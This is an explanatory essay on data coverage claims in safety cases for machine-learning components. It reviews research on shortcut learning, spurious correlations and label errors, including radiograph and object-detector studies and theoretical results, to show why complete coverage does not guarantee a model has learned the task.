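# Shortcut learning, spurious correlations and label errors as objections to data coverage claims

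## What does a data coverage claim say, and what is it meant to show?

A data coverage claim is a claim that a dataset contains enough samples of every combination of operating conditions that a system's developers specified. Developers make such claims when they want to use a machine-learning component where its mistakes could hurt someone, for instance to read road signs in a car. They cannot check the component's rules line by line, as they would with ordinary software, because a training procedure extracted those rules from data. Instead, they argue that because the dataset contains the fog, darkness and half-hidden signs that the car will meet, the component should cope with all of them.

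Two findings about machine learning count against this argument. First, a model can reach the right answer by relying on a cue that merely accompanies it in the data, such as the background behind an animal. Researchers call such a decision rule a shortcut. Second, the labels, which are the answers recorded as correct, contain errors. Which part of the argument each finding weakens depends on the argument's structure, and stating the argument precisely requires terms from machine learning and safety engineering.

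### Labelled examples and operating conditions

Most of the components at issue are built by supervised learning. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formal description. Developers gather *n* pairs of inputs and labels, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). For a sign classifier, each input is an image and its label is the name of the sign, which a person usually supplies. The developers assume that some unknown function *f* links inputs to labels. Training searches for a function *h* that approximates *f*, by adjusting the parameters of *h* to reduce a loss, which measures how far the outputs of *h* are from the labels. The loss depends only on the pairs in the training set, so any *h* that reproduces those labels has a low loss, whether or not it resembles *f* on other inputs.

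Developers hold some data back because the model is meant to handle inputs that nobody has collected yet. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) describes the common three-way split into a training set, from which the algorithm learns its parameters; a validation set, for tuning settings such as the number of layers; and a test set, which stands in for future inputs when developers judge the finished model.

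Engineers specify which future conditions they mean with an operational design domain, or ODD. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, uses the definition in the driving-automation standard SAE J3016, which defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving system is specifically designed to function, including limits on environment, geography and time of day. Mattioli and colleagues derive a dataset's specification from the ODD by listing attributes. These are explicit, interpretable properties of each sample, such as weather or occlusion (how much of an object is hidden by something else). A coverage cell is one combination of attribute values, such as night, heavy rain and 50% occlusion.

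Coverage can then be measured by counting. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the *t*-way combinatorial coverage of a dataset as the number of valid combinations of *t* attribute values that appear in it, divided by the number of valid combinations that exist. When *t* is two, full coverage requires every valid pair of values, such as fog with night. When *t* equals the number of attributes, it requires every cell, that is, every valid combination of values for all the attributes. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, who work on aircraft collision avoidance at the German Aerospace Center, treat a cell as covered once it contains a single data point.

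### The safety case around the data

A coverage claim is usually part of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top-level claim might be "the sign detector meets its safety requirements on these roads". The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones until each is small enough for a piece of evidence, such as a test report or an analysis of a dataset, to support it directly. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) uses the word "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the step from the evidence to the claim.

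Regulators have begun to rely on both ideas. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the regulation follows a safety-case approach, which leaves manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems are safe. In aviation, Stefani and colleagues quote European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance that the test data must cover the whole ODD.

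*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the most explicit account of how data enter a safety case. It sets out a six-stage method from the University of York. Developers define the component's scope, turn the system's safety requirements into testable requirements for the model, prepare the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. In the worked example of Paterson and colleagues, one system-level requirement is that the detector must find a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. The developers translate this and two other requirements into a minimum score on a standard accuracy measure, which the model must reach across listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

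### Four requirements on the data

In the data stage of AMLAS, developers write requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. They then collect data to meet these requirements and validate the result.

Relevance is how well the data match the place of use. A developer might require that every image come from a camera position like the one on the vehicle, which rules out aerial views of the road. Validation means examining how the samples differ from the real environment and justifying each choice made in collecting, processing or simulating them. In the stop-sign example, the images came from Germany but the car was to drive in the United Kingdom, so the developers had to find and remove images of signs that do not occur on British roads.

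Coverage claims fall under completeness, which Hawkins and colleagues define relative to "a set of measurable dimensions of the operating domain". Validating completeness means searching systematically for areas with no data. A continuous quantity such as rainfall has infinitely many values, so developers divide it into levels and argue that the levels are fine enough. Paterson and colleagues require samples for each viable combination of their six attributes. The levels they list give 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. They report that a check found too few images with heavy rain and that synthetic images made up the shortfall. This check considered only one attribute, so it doesn't show whether the data include heavy rain together with thick fog and a half-hidden sign.

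Accuracy covers measurement and labels. If a model must place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position, the labellers need a rule for which point counts as a pedestrian's position, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest the point of the body closest to the roadway. To validate accuracy, they propose analysing the labelling process (in a bush-fire dataset, checking that at least three people agreed on each label), having experts review a subset, and drawing on several sources so that a fault in one sensor does not affect all the data. They also cite a study in eye medicine by Krause and colleagues, in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three retinal specialists decided the labels by adjudicating each case together than when the labels came from the same specialists' majority vote.

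Balance is the distribution of samples across classes and across features that matter for safety. Hawkins and colleagues give the cautionary example of a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from male patients although doctors would use the model for both sexes. Developers validate balance mostly by counting samples. Where a class is naturally rare and the counts stay uneven, they record the imbalance and justify it.

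The four properties come from an earlier survey, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), which defines completeness more broadly than AMLAS does. Its definition includes suitable combinations of features, and its example of an incomplete dataset is one with an inappropriate correlation between the image background and the type of animal. By that standard, a dataset that encourages shortcut learning is incomplete. But a developer who validates completeness by counting cells can notice such a correlation only if "background" is one of the attributes. The survey lists completeness across the operational domain as an open challenge, and AMLAS makes it tractable by tying it to named, measurable dimensions. The coverage claims at issue here are about completeness in this countable sense.

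### 16,856 cells

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate completeness with a system that sorts road signs into 43 classes. They list three attributes: seven times of day, from early morning to night; seven types of weather (clear, and light or heavy rain, fog and snow); and eight levels of occlusion, from 0 to 70% in steps of ten. Each class can appear in 7 × 7 × 8 = 392 conditions, which makes 16,856 combinations across the 43 classes. A systematic check might find that the dataset has no example of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning.

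Covering every cell takes far more images than covering every pair of values. The same four lists produce only 1,107 pairs, and 344 well-chosen images could include them all.

Suppose the check finds at least one image for every cell. Then no listed condition is wholly absent, so the developers can rule out one familiar cause of failure, such as using a model in snow when its data contained none. They also have images with which to test each condition. But one image per cell is weak evidence of accuracy. If a tester runs one image from a cell and the model classifies it correctly, the true error rate in that cell could still be as high as 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To claim at least 95% accuracy in a cell with the same confidence, the tester needs 59 independent images and no mistakes, which comes to 994,504 images across all 16,856 cells. Successive frames of one video would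 not count as independent. These calculations also don't address how the model got its answers.

Hawkins and colleagues do not expect developers to fill the table. They write that "for most practical systems completeness is not possible", and that the value of the exercise lies in identifying the gaps and explaining why they do not undermine the assurance of the system. Paterson and colleagues repeat the point four years later. The size of a dataset is a poor guide to its coverage, as the collision-avoidance data of Stefani and colleagues show. Their database held 1.97 million rows, but these fell into only 6,455 of 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. After the researchers removed combinations that were not critical or could not physically produce a conflict, 2,001 of 76,416 cells had data, or 2.62%. The scenarios behind the database were not designed for coverage, so a purpose-built dataset would do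 better.

### From full cells to a safe system

To isolate the effect of shortcuts and label errors, it helps to grant the developers what they seldom have, a dataset with no empty cells. The inference from that dataset to safety then has five steps:

1. Every listed cell is populated.
2. The labels are right.
3. The model therefore learned the task in each cell.
4. Test results in the cells predict behaviour in use.
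5. Behaviour in the operating domain is acceptably safe.

The five steps set out what a reader has to accept before coverage can count in favour of safety at all. They are a reconstruction, and would be somewhat unfair to AMLAS if read as a summary of it. Hawkins and colleagues state that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements; the data need only make such a model possible. They therefore add separate stages for training and verification, and keep the verification data away from the people who build the model. Stefani and colleagues likewise call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety, since a data point in a cell shows only that someone exercised the condition, and the model may still behave incorrectly there.

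Steps 1 and 2 are about the dataset, and developers can check them by counting and by re-examining labels. Step 3 infers something about the inside of a model. The argument depends mostly on this inference, because many different functions *h* can achieve a low loss on populated cells.

Support for step 4 has to come from the test data resembling future inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) traces this to a "closed-world assumption" under which developers have historically trained models, that all future inputs will come from the same distribution as the training data. Filling every cell with data does not establish that resemblance. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) separates completeness, whether the data span the combinations in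 the ODD, from representativeness, whether the data follow the distribution that the ODD prescribes. EASA wants both, but its guidance sets no numerical threshold for either.

Recommendations for test data also conflict somewhat. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) recommends that developers who want to measure operational performance include each condition in the proportion they expect in use. Paterson and colleagues want verification data that over-represent difficult cases, and say that such data need be neither balanced nor complete. Both recommendations are sensible for their different purposes. A deliberately hard test set is good at exposing failures, but its average score does not estimate the failure rate on the road. Step 5 requires such an estimate. It also requires a decision about how much risk is tolerable, which comes from the safety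 analysis of the whole vehicle.

Shortcuts put step 3 in question because a model can classify the images in every cell correctly without having learned the task. They also put step 4 in question when the test images contain the same accompanying cue as the training images, because the score then stays high until the cue changes in use. Label errors directly contradict step 2, which in turn weakens step 3, because the model trains on some wrong answers, and step 4, because testers score the model against some wrong answers.

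## What is a shortcut, and where have models that tested well been found to use one?

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues proposed "shortcut" as a common name for failures that researchers had described separately, in which a model relies on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer. Their examples include an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that worked well on scans from the hospitals that supplied its training data but poorly elsewhere. The detector had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on its scans, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had higher rates than others.

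The idea is older than machine learning. Psychologists know it from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was following the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

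### Why a test from the same source misses it

In a toy example of the problem, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: look at the shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or look at the location. The network learned location. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes to other places.

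Developers usually split their data at random, so the test pictures have the same arrangement as the training pictures. If the shape rule and the location rule give the same output on every picture this source can produce, they will get the same score on any test set drawn from it, and collecting more pictures from the source would not distinguish them.

Real cues seldom agree with the label in every image. If a cue agrees with the label in 95% of images, a model that uses only the cue scores about 95%. On 10,000 test images, it makes about 500 mistakes, which look like an ordinary error rate unless someone sorts the images by the cue. The model is right on every image where cue and label agree and wrong on every image where they conflict. Researchers therefore group the samples by label and cue, and report the accuracy in the group the model handles worst. This is called worst-group accuracy,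 and here it would be 0%. But a tester can compute it only for a cue that somebody has thought to record, just as a coverage check can include only the listed attributes.

### Spurious correlations

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines a shortcut more formally. A task maps a set of input features to a target, such as the name of a bird. The relevant features are those the task's designers want the answer to depend on. A correlation between the target and any other feature is spurious. A model uses a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation.

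On this definition, whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task, not on how strong the correlation is. If the task is to separate waterbirds from landbirds by their bodies, the link between waterbirds and water is spurious. If the task were to classify birds by habitat, the water would be relevant instead of the bird's body. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious. An earlier definition ruled this out by requiring that a spurious feature not predict the target.

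Spurious correlations can come from the world or from the way people collect data. Waterbirds do spend more time on water, whereas a photographer's signature that appears only on waterbird pictures is an accident of collection. The difference matters to a safety case because better collection can remove the signature, but a dataset that faithfully represents the operating domain will reproduce the link between waterbirds and water.

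The two definitions also differ on some cases. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on different data. The later definition is based on what the model relies on, so a rule can be a shortcut before it has failed on any data.

### Chest radiographs and COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt and audited this kind of model in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The figures here come from their preprint. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2021, according to their department at the University of Washington (Allen School, 2021).

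The team built two datasets, each from two public repositories. For Dataset I, they took the COVID-negative images from a repository of the US National Institutes of Health, which held 112,120 radiographs of 30,805 patients at a single hospital. The positive images came from an online collection of 408 radiographs of 262 patients, which its curators had gathered from scientific articles and websites. The published models used data combined in the same way. As a result, every systematic difference between the two repositories, such as the style of the lettering, perfectly predicted the diagnosis.

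Dataset II was an attempt to draw positive and negative images from more similar sources. The negative images came from a repository of 96,270 radiographs of 63,939 patients at a hospital in Valencia, Spain, and the positive images from a repository of 1,596 radiographs of 1,015 patients in the same regional hospital system. One research team had published both repositories, but they covered different periods, and the positive images came from more hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues discarded side views and images of patients lying down from both datasets, so the models were given fewer images than these totals.

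A network trained on Dataset I performed very well on unseen images from Dataset I but lost half of its predictive performance on Dataset II. The team measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the model scores a random positive image above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5, so the network presumably lost half of its margin over guessing. A network trained on Dataset II also performed well on its own data and poorly on Dataset I, so drawing both classes from one region had not solved the problem.

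A model can do worse at a new hospital for reasons other than shortcuts, and the team checked several. Simpler networks and networks with a simpler labelling scheme showed the same gap. The labels also differed somewhat in meaning, because X-rays in scientific articles tend to show visible disease, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests. But the gap persisted when the team counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

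The most direct evidence comes from an intervention test, which changes one cue in an input, keeps the object of interest fixed and measures how the output changes. Radiographs carry laterality markers, which show the patient's left or right side, and their style differed between the repositories. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative image. The swap raised the negative image's predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. By their reported *p*-values, four of these swaps changed the negative image's output at least as much as the marker swap did, and none did so for the positive image. These figures come from one pair of images, so they show how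 much a marker can change the model's output but not how often it determines the prediction.

Some shortcuts kept working at the new hospitals, so a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut too. The patient's position in the frame differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, and the models used it. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of one image raised the log odds by 6.57. The team also found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, at hospitals that supplied no training data. If the disease is more common among men at both the training hospitals and the new ones, a model could gain accuracy at both by recognising men.

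DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease. This is plausible, but they inferred it and did not measure it. They showed that a network can recognise sex and beam direction, but did not show that the COVID-19 models used these cues.

Nobody collected either dataset against a list of operating conditions, so the study does not test a coverage claim. It does show that such a list would have needed to include source repository. Each dataset would then have had four combinations of source and diagnosis, two of them empty. A list limited to age, sex and severity could have had images for every combination without revealing this gap. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every institution contribute both positive and negative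 images, which would fill the empty combinations.

In *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021) found an even larger drop. They trained three published designs on COVIDx, a widely used open dataset, to sort X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and no pneumonia. Accuracy was 86% to 88% on the COVIDx test set and 22% to 45% on 1,369 images from a teaching hospital trust in Leeds. Labelling every Leeds image "COVID-19" would have been 45% accurate.

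Shortcuts probably explain part of this. For example, nearly all the children's X-rays in COVIDx were in the class of other pneumonias, so a model could use signs of age to rule out COVID-19. But the task had also changed. The pneumonia class in COVIDx included many other lung conditions, and its normal class excluded abnormal lungs, which made the classes easier to separate than they are in a hospital. COVIDx also had no specification of which conditions it should cover.

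### Object detectors on new backgrounds

A classifier labels what an image shows, while a detector must also find each object and draw a box around it, as a car's perception system does. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) ran intervention tests on five detectors, from the long-established Faster R-CNN to recent real-time models. They used COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 80 types of labelled object. They cut objects out of the photographs and pasted them onto pictures of other places, chosen to contain no detectable objects.

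To order the backgrounds from unusual to usual, they used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For an object *o* and a type of place *p*,

NPMI(*o*, *p*) = log[P(*o*, *p*) / (P(*o*) P(*p*))] / (−log P(*o*, *p*)).

The value is zero when an object and a place occur together as often as chance predicts, positive when more often, and negative when less often. A pizza in a pizzeria has a value of 0.87, and a pizza in a Zen garden −0.18. The researchers placed each object on backgrounds from 30 levels of this scale. The main results compare the edited images with the originals for 1,079 photographs that each have a single labelled object.

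| Detector | Missed detections | False alarms | Average precision, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | 81% |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | 87% |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | 93% |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | 78% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | 89% |

The changes are relative, so a detector that missed 4 objects in 100 before the edit would miss about 13 after a 227% increase. Average precision, the usual summary score for detectors, hides much of this. YOLO26M kept 93% of its original score while missing more than two and a half times as many objects, and a missed pedestrian is usually the worse mistake for a car.

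The fall in false alarms suggests that the detectors made fewer detections on unfamiliar backgrounds and did not start confusing one object with another, though part of the fall may come from choosing backgrounds with nothing in them to detect. On the least compatible fifth of backgrounds, the share of objects for which a detector proposed any well-placed box fell by 22.5%, while its average confidence in the boxes it did propose fell by only 3.3%, so lowering the confidence threshold recovered only part of the lost detections.

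Editing alone does not seem to explain why missed detections rose by 90% to 227% when objects were pasted into new scenes. In another experiment, Zlotnikov and colleagues cut objects out and moved them within their original photographs, which also involves editing, and missed detections rose by at most 41% in any detector, though the two experiments used different images. For the new scenes, they trimmed and softened the edges of each object, adjusted its brightness by up to 15% to match its surroundings, and blurred it slightly. Changing these steps left the overall pattern intact. None of the steps corrects shadows, perspective or the direction of the light, however, so some of the effect could still come from the editing.

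The researchers also tested the detectors on unedited photographs. They scored 36,335 labelled objects by how usual their surroundings were and divided them into five equal groups. In the group with the least usual surroundings, the detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects than in the middle group. This supports the main finding, but the comparison is less controlled because an object in an odd place may also be smaller or more hidden than usual.

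The detectors did best when object and place occurred together about as often as chance predicts, and somewhat worse in the most typical surroundings. In the unedited photographs, missed detections in typical surroundings were 8% to 23% higher than in the middle group. Simple reliance on familiar backgrounds doesn't explain this result. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn a narrow pattern of how an object looks in its usual place, and fail when a scene matches that pattern only partly. They have not tested this explanation separately.

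COCO is a general photograph collection, not a dataset built to an operational design domain, so ContextShift does not show how a detector behaves after its developers have filled a specified set of cells. It is relevant to coverage because it varies the type of place. Lists of driving conditions usually contain weather, light and occlusion, none of which the experiment deliberately changed. A developer who added type of place at the same level of detail would need 365 values, which with 80 object types makes 29,200 combinations before including weather.

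### Larger models and more data

The networks in these studies were trained on comparatively small datasets. Developers increasingly start from large models that other organisations have trained on images and captions from the web, which might be varied enough to break most spurious correlations. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 of these models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and training sets of 13 million to 12.8 billion images. Without further training, the models classify an image by comparing it with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a sedan car".

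Their hardest test was UrbanCars, a set of composite images that each show a car, a background and an additional object, such as a traffic light or a cow. Each of the three can be typical of the city or the country, which makes eight groups of images. Larger models were clearly better at ordinary image recognition, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between number of parameters and accuracy. But the correlation between number of parameters and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Three models with ordinary accuracy between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31%, 74% and 86%, where random guessing would get 50%.

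The amount of training data mattered more, with a correlation of 0.41, and so did its quality. Models trained on one filtered dataset of about two billion images averaged 79% in their worst group, compared with 54% for models trained on unfiltered web data of similar size. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested similar models and also found that size alone did not guarantee robustness and that models trained on curated data relied less on the background.

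Worst-group accuracy is an imperfect measure of shortcuts, because a model that called every car a city car would also do badly in its worst group without using the background. UrbanCars is still the closest of these tests to a coverage table, with three listed attributes and test images in all eight cells. But the models' training data was not built from such a list, so the result shows that size does not make up for shortcuts. It does not show what a model learns when its training cells are full.

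Chatbot-style vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, have the problem too. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, erased objects from photographs, left the things that usually accompany them, and asked models whether the erased objects were there. To isolate the effect of the scene, they took each model's error rate on these questions and subtracted its error rate on questions about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image. Across 18 models, this measure of reliance on the scene had a rank correlation of 0.78 with how often the models reported absent objects in unedited photographs.

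Ordinary test results were a poor guide to which models would fail. Among 21 candidates, InternVL3-14B made the fewest errors on ordinary questions. But it was wrong 31.2% of the time on a set of OpenImages photographs where the scene suggested the wrong answer to 80% of the questions. Mohammad and Younis picked another model by adding its reliance on the scene to its ordinary error rate, and that model was wrong 18.4% of the time. The effect also varied greatly with the source of the images. On a similar set of COCO photographs, InternVL3-14B was wrong only 6.4% of the time.

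Commercial models have shown the same weakness on questions that researchers selected to expose it. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept 124 in which they could trace the error to a misleading cue, such as an umbrella on a sunny day. OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 85% of ordinary questions but only 50% of questions about new images built around these cues, where guessing would score about 41%. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, by Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on ordinary images to 46.7% on images that showed something unusual, such as an animal with the wrong number of wings. The prompts drew attention to the usual answer, so this was a stress test. Neither study sampled its questions from a defined operating domain, so these scores do not estimate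 how often the models would fail in one.

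## Why would a model learn a shortcut when every listed combination is in its data?

In the COVID-19 study, two of the four combinations of source and diagnosis were empty, so nothing in the training data contradicted the shortcut. Adding images of the missing combinations should help, because the shortcut gets every image wrong in which cue and label conflict. The task may also have a stable feature, a property whose relation to the correct label stays the same across conditions, such as the bird's body when the task is to name the bird. If that feature alone determines the label, a model can reach zero training error without using the shortcut. But standard training often still produces a model that relies on the shortcut.

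### Four full cells

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, reproduced the problem in an artificial task small enough to analyse completely. Each sample has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a cue *z*, which equals *y* in 90% of samples and −*y* in the rest. The model receives 300 numbers:

x = (10*z*, *y*, δ₁, …, δ₂₉₈).

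The first number is the cue, multiplied by ten so that the model learns it quickly. The second is the label itself, so it is a perfect stable feature. The other 298 are random noise, drawn separately for each sample, and represent the incidental details that differ between photographs.

The researchers trained on 1,000 samples. If label and cue are the two listed attributes, the coverage table has four cells:

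| Label | Cue | Training samples (about) | Accuracy on new samples (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 450 | 90% |
| −1 | −1 | 450 | 90% |
| +1 | −1 | 50 | 30% |
| −1 | +1 | 50 | 30% |

Puli and colleagues report one accuracy for the two agreeing cells combined and one for the two conflicting cells combined. The task's symmetry implies that both cells in a pair have the same accuracy.

The model is linear, so it multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and predicts the sign of the total. A weight of 1 on the second number and 0 on all the others would classify every sample correctly, regardless of the cue. Training produced different weights, which also classified every training sample correctly. But when the researchers reversed the correlation, so that the cue agreed with the label in only 10% of samples, the model scored below 40%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing.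 This was after 50,000 passes through the data, with a training loss of around a billionth, so the failure was not caused by stopping training too early.

In this example, every cell contains data and every label is correct, so the first two steps of the argument from coverage hold. The third step, that the model therefore learned the task in each cell, is false.

### Large margins and memorised noise

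Puli and colleagues' explanation starts from the loss. A sample's margin is its label multiplied by the model's total. The margin is positive when the prediction is right, and it then grows as the total moves further from zero. The standard classification loss, log-loss or cross-entropy, is log(1 + e^(−margin)) for each sample. It shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps changing the weights even after every prediction is right, and the samples with the smallest margins influence those changes most.

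An earlier theorem implies that this process tends towards the max-margin classifier, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that give every training sample a margin of at least 1. To get a margin of 1 from the stable feature alone, the model needs a weight of 1, which adds 1 to the sum. Because the cue is ten times larger, a weight of 0.1 on it gives the same margin on the 900 agreeing samples and adds only 0.01.

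The cue alone gives the 100 conflicting samples a margin of −1, so the model has to correct them some other way, and it can use the noise. Suppose the noise weights are a small multiple γ of the sum of the conflicting samples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. Each conflicting sample's own term in that sum raises its margin by about γ*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. An agreeing sample has no term in the sum, so the products of its noise coordinates and the weights are as often negative as positive and mostly cancel. Its margin therefore changes by an amount that grows only as √*d*. With enough dimensions, the model can correct all the conflicting samples while barely affecting the others.

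If we ignore random fluctuations, this correction adds about 4*k*/*d* to the squared norm of the weights, where *k* is the number of conflicting samples. With 100 conflicting samples and 100,000 dimensions, it would add 0.004. With 300 dimensions it adds about 1.3, which is more than using the stable feature adds, so the model in the experiment must have used the stable feature as well as the cue and the noise. The accuracies of 90% and 30% imply that the cue moved the model's total about 2.4 times as far as the stable feature did.

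Memorised noise doesn't help the model on new samples, because their noise is different. The model relies on the cue instead, so it does worse than guessing wherever the cue is wrong.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, tested the role of noise by removing it from a nearly identical task. Without noise, the model learned the cue first, but the conflicting samples then made it shift to the stable feature, and it did well on new samples of both kinds. With noise, it memorised the conflicting samples and never shifted. Larger networks seem to behave similarly. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), interfering with selected parts of trained networks sharply lowered accuracy on the minority groups but hardly changed it on the majority groups, which suggests that the networks had stored the minority examples in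 those parts.

### When the theorem applies

Puli and colleagues also proved that this outcome is not an accident of one run. For *n* training samples, *k* of them conflicting, *d* dimensions and a cue scaled up by a factor *B*, their theorem has four conditions:

- *n* > *N*₀: the training set is larger than some fixed size.
- *k* < *n*/10: fewer than a tenth of the samples conflict with the cue.
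- *d* ≥ *C*₁*k* log(3*n*): there are many noise dimensions for each conflicting sample.
- *B* > *C*₂√(*d*/*k*): the cue is large enough.

*N*₀, *C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3*n*), the max-margin classifier depends more on the cue than on the stable feature, so its accuracy on new conflicting samples is at most 50%.

The theorem does not require more parameters than samples. The experiment had 300 weights and 1,000 samples, and a corollary extends the proof to cases where *d* is smaller than *n*. This matters because researchers often blame shortcuts on models large enough to memorise anything, and a developer might hope to avoid them by using a small model.

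The theorem, however, is proved only for sizes far from those used in practice. The value of *C*₁ in the proof is about 5.6 million, so with roughly 100 conflicting samples out of 1,000, the theorem would need more than four billion dimensions. With a billion samples and 900 million dimensions, the corollary covers at most seven conflicting samples. Constants in proofs of this kind are usually much larger than necessary, and the effect appeared in the experiment at a size the theorem does not cover. But a developer cannot use the theorem to determine whether a particular dataset is at risk. The effect is also not universal. In another run with 1,000 samples but only 200 dimensions, the model gave the cue some weight but still scored 100% on the test.

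The researchers found that a two-layer neural network trained on 3,000 samples with 100 dimensions failed in the same way as the basic linear model, also scoring below 40% when the correlation was reversed. Penalising large weights, a common remedy for memorisation, raised a linear model's accuracy to only about 50%. Stronger penalties lowered it, because they favour the cue, which the model can use with smaller weights than the other features need.

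### Simpler features first

An older explanation, from Geirhos and colleagues, is that the usual training procedure favours simple functions, and that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated two properties of a feature: predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, and availability, how easily a model can extract it. When they made a cue 64 times larger than the main feature, neural networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would, even though the cue was right 85% of the time and the main feature 90%. An image classifier also relied too heavily on the cue when it was the larger of two coloured shapes. This may be why backgrounds, which fill most of a photograph, are such common shortcuts.

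Hermann and colleagues found almost no such bias in linear models, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues. The difference probably comes from the data. Hermann and colleagues used inputs that combined just two features, with no separate noise for a linear model to memorise, and neither feature predicted the label perfectly. Their result therefore resembles the noise-free case of Bayat and colleagues.

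Puli and colleagues point out that a preference for simple features early in training does not by itself explain why the model fails to learn the better feature later. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) offer a possible answer in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their task, each input is a list of *d* values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match, a rule known as exclusive-or (XOR). Neither value alone carries any information about the label, so a model has to combine them. The third value is a cue that agrees with the label except in a share λ of the samples, and the remaining values are noise.

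The analysis uses a two-layer network trained on fresh samples at every step, which rules out memorisation. At first the weights on the cue grow exponentially, because the cue predicts the label by itself. The weights for the XOR rule also grow, but from a much smaller start. Soon the cue gives large margins to the samples where it agrees with the label. Samples with large margins barely change the weights, so the network nearly stops learning the XOR rule, even though it could still have learned the rule from those samples.

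The theorem assumes that λ shrinks faster than 1/log *d* as *d* increases. It concludes that, after about as many samples as the network would need to learn XOR without the cue, accuracy tends to 100% on agreeing samples and to 0% on conflicting ones. The number of conflicting samples can still grow without limit as their share shrinks, for example when λ is 1/(log *d*)², because the theorem also requires ever larger batches of data. The conflicting cells can therefore contain any number of samples while accuracy in them falls toward zero.

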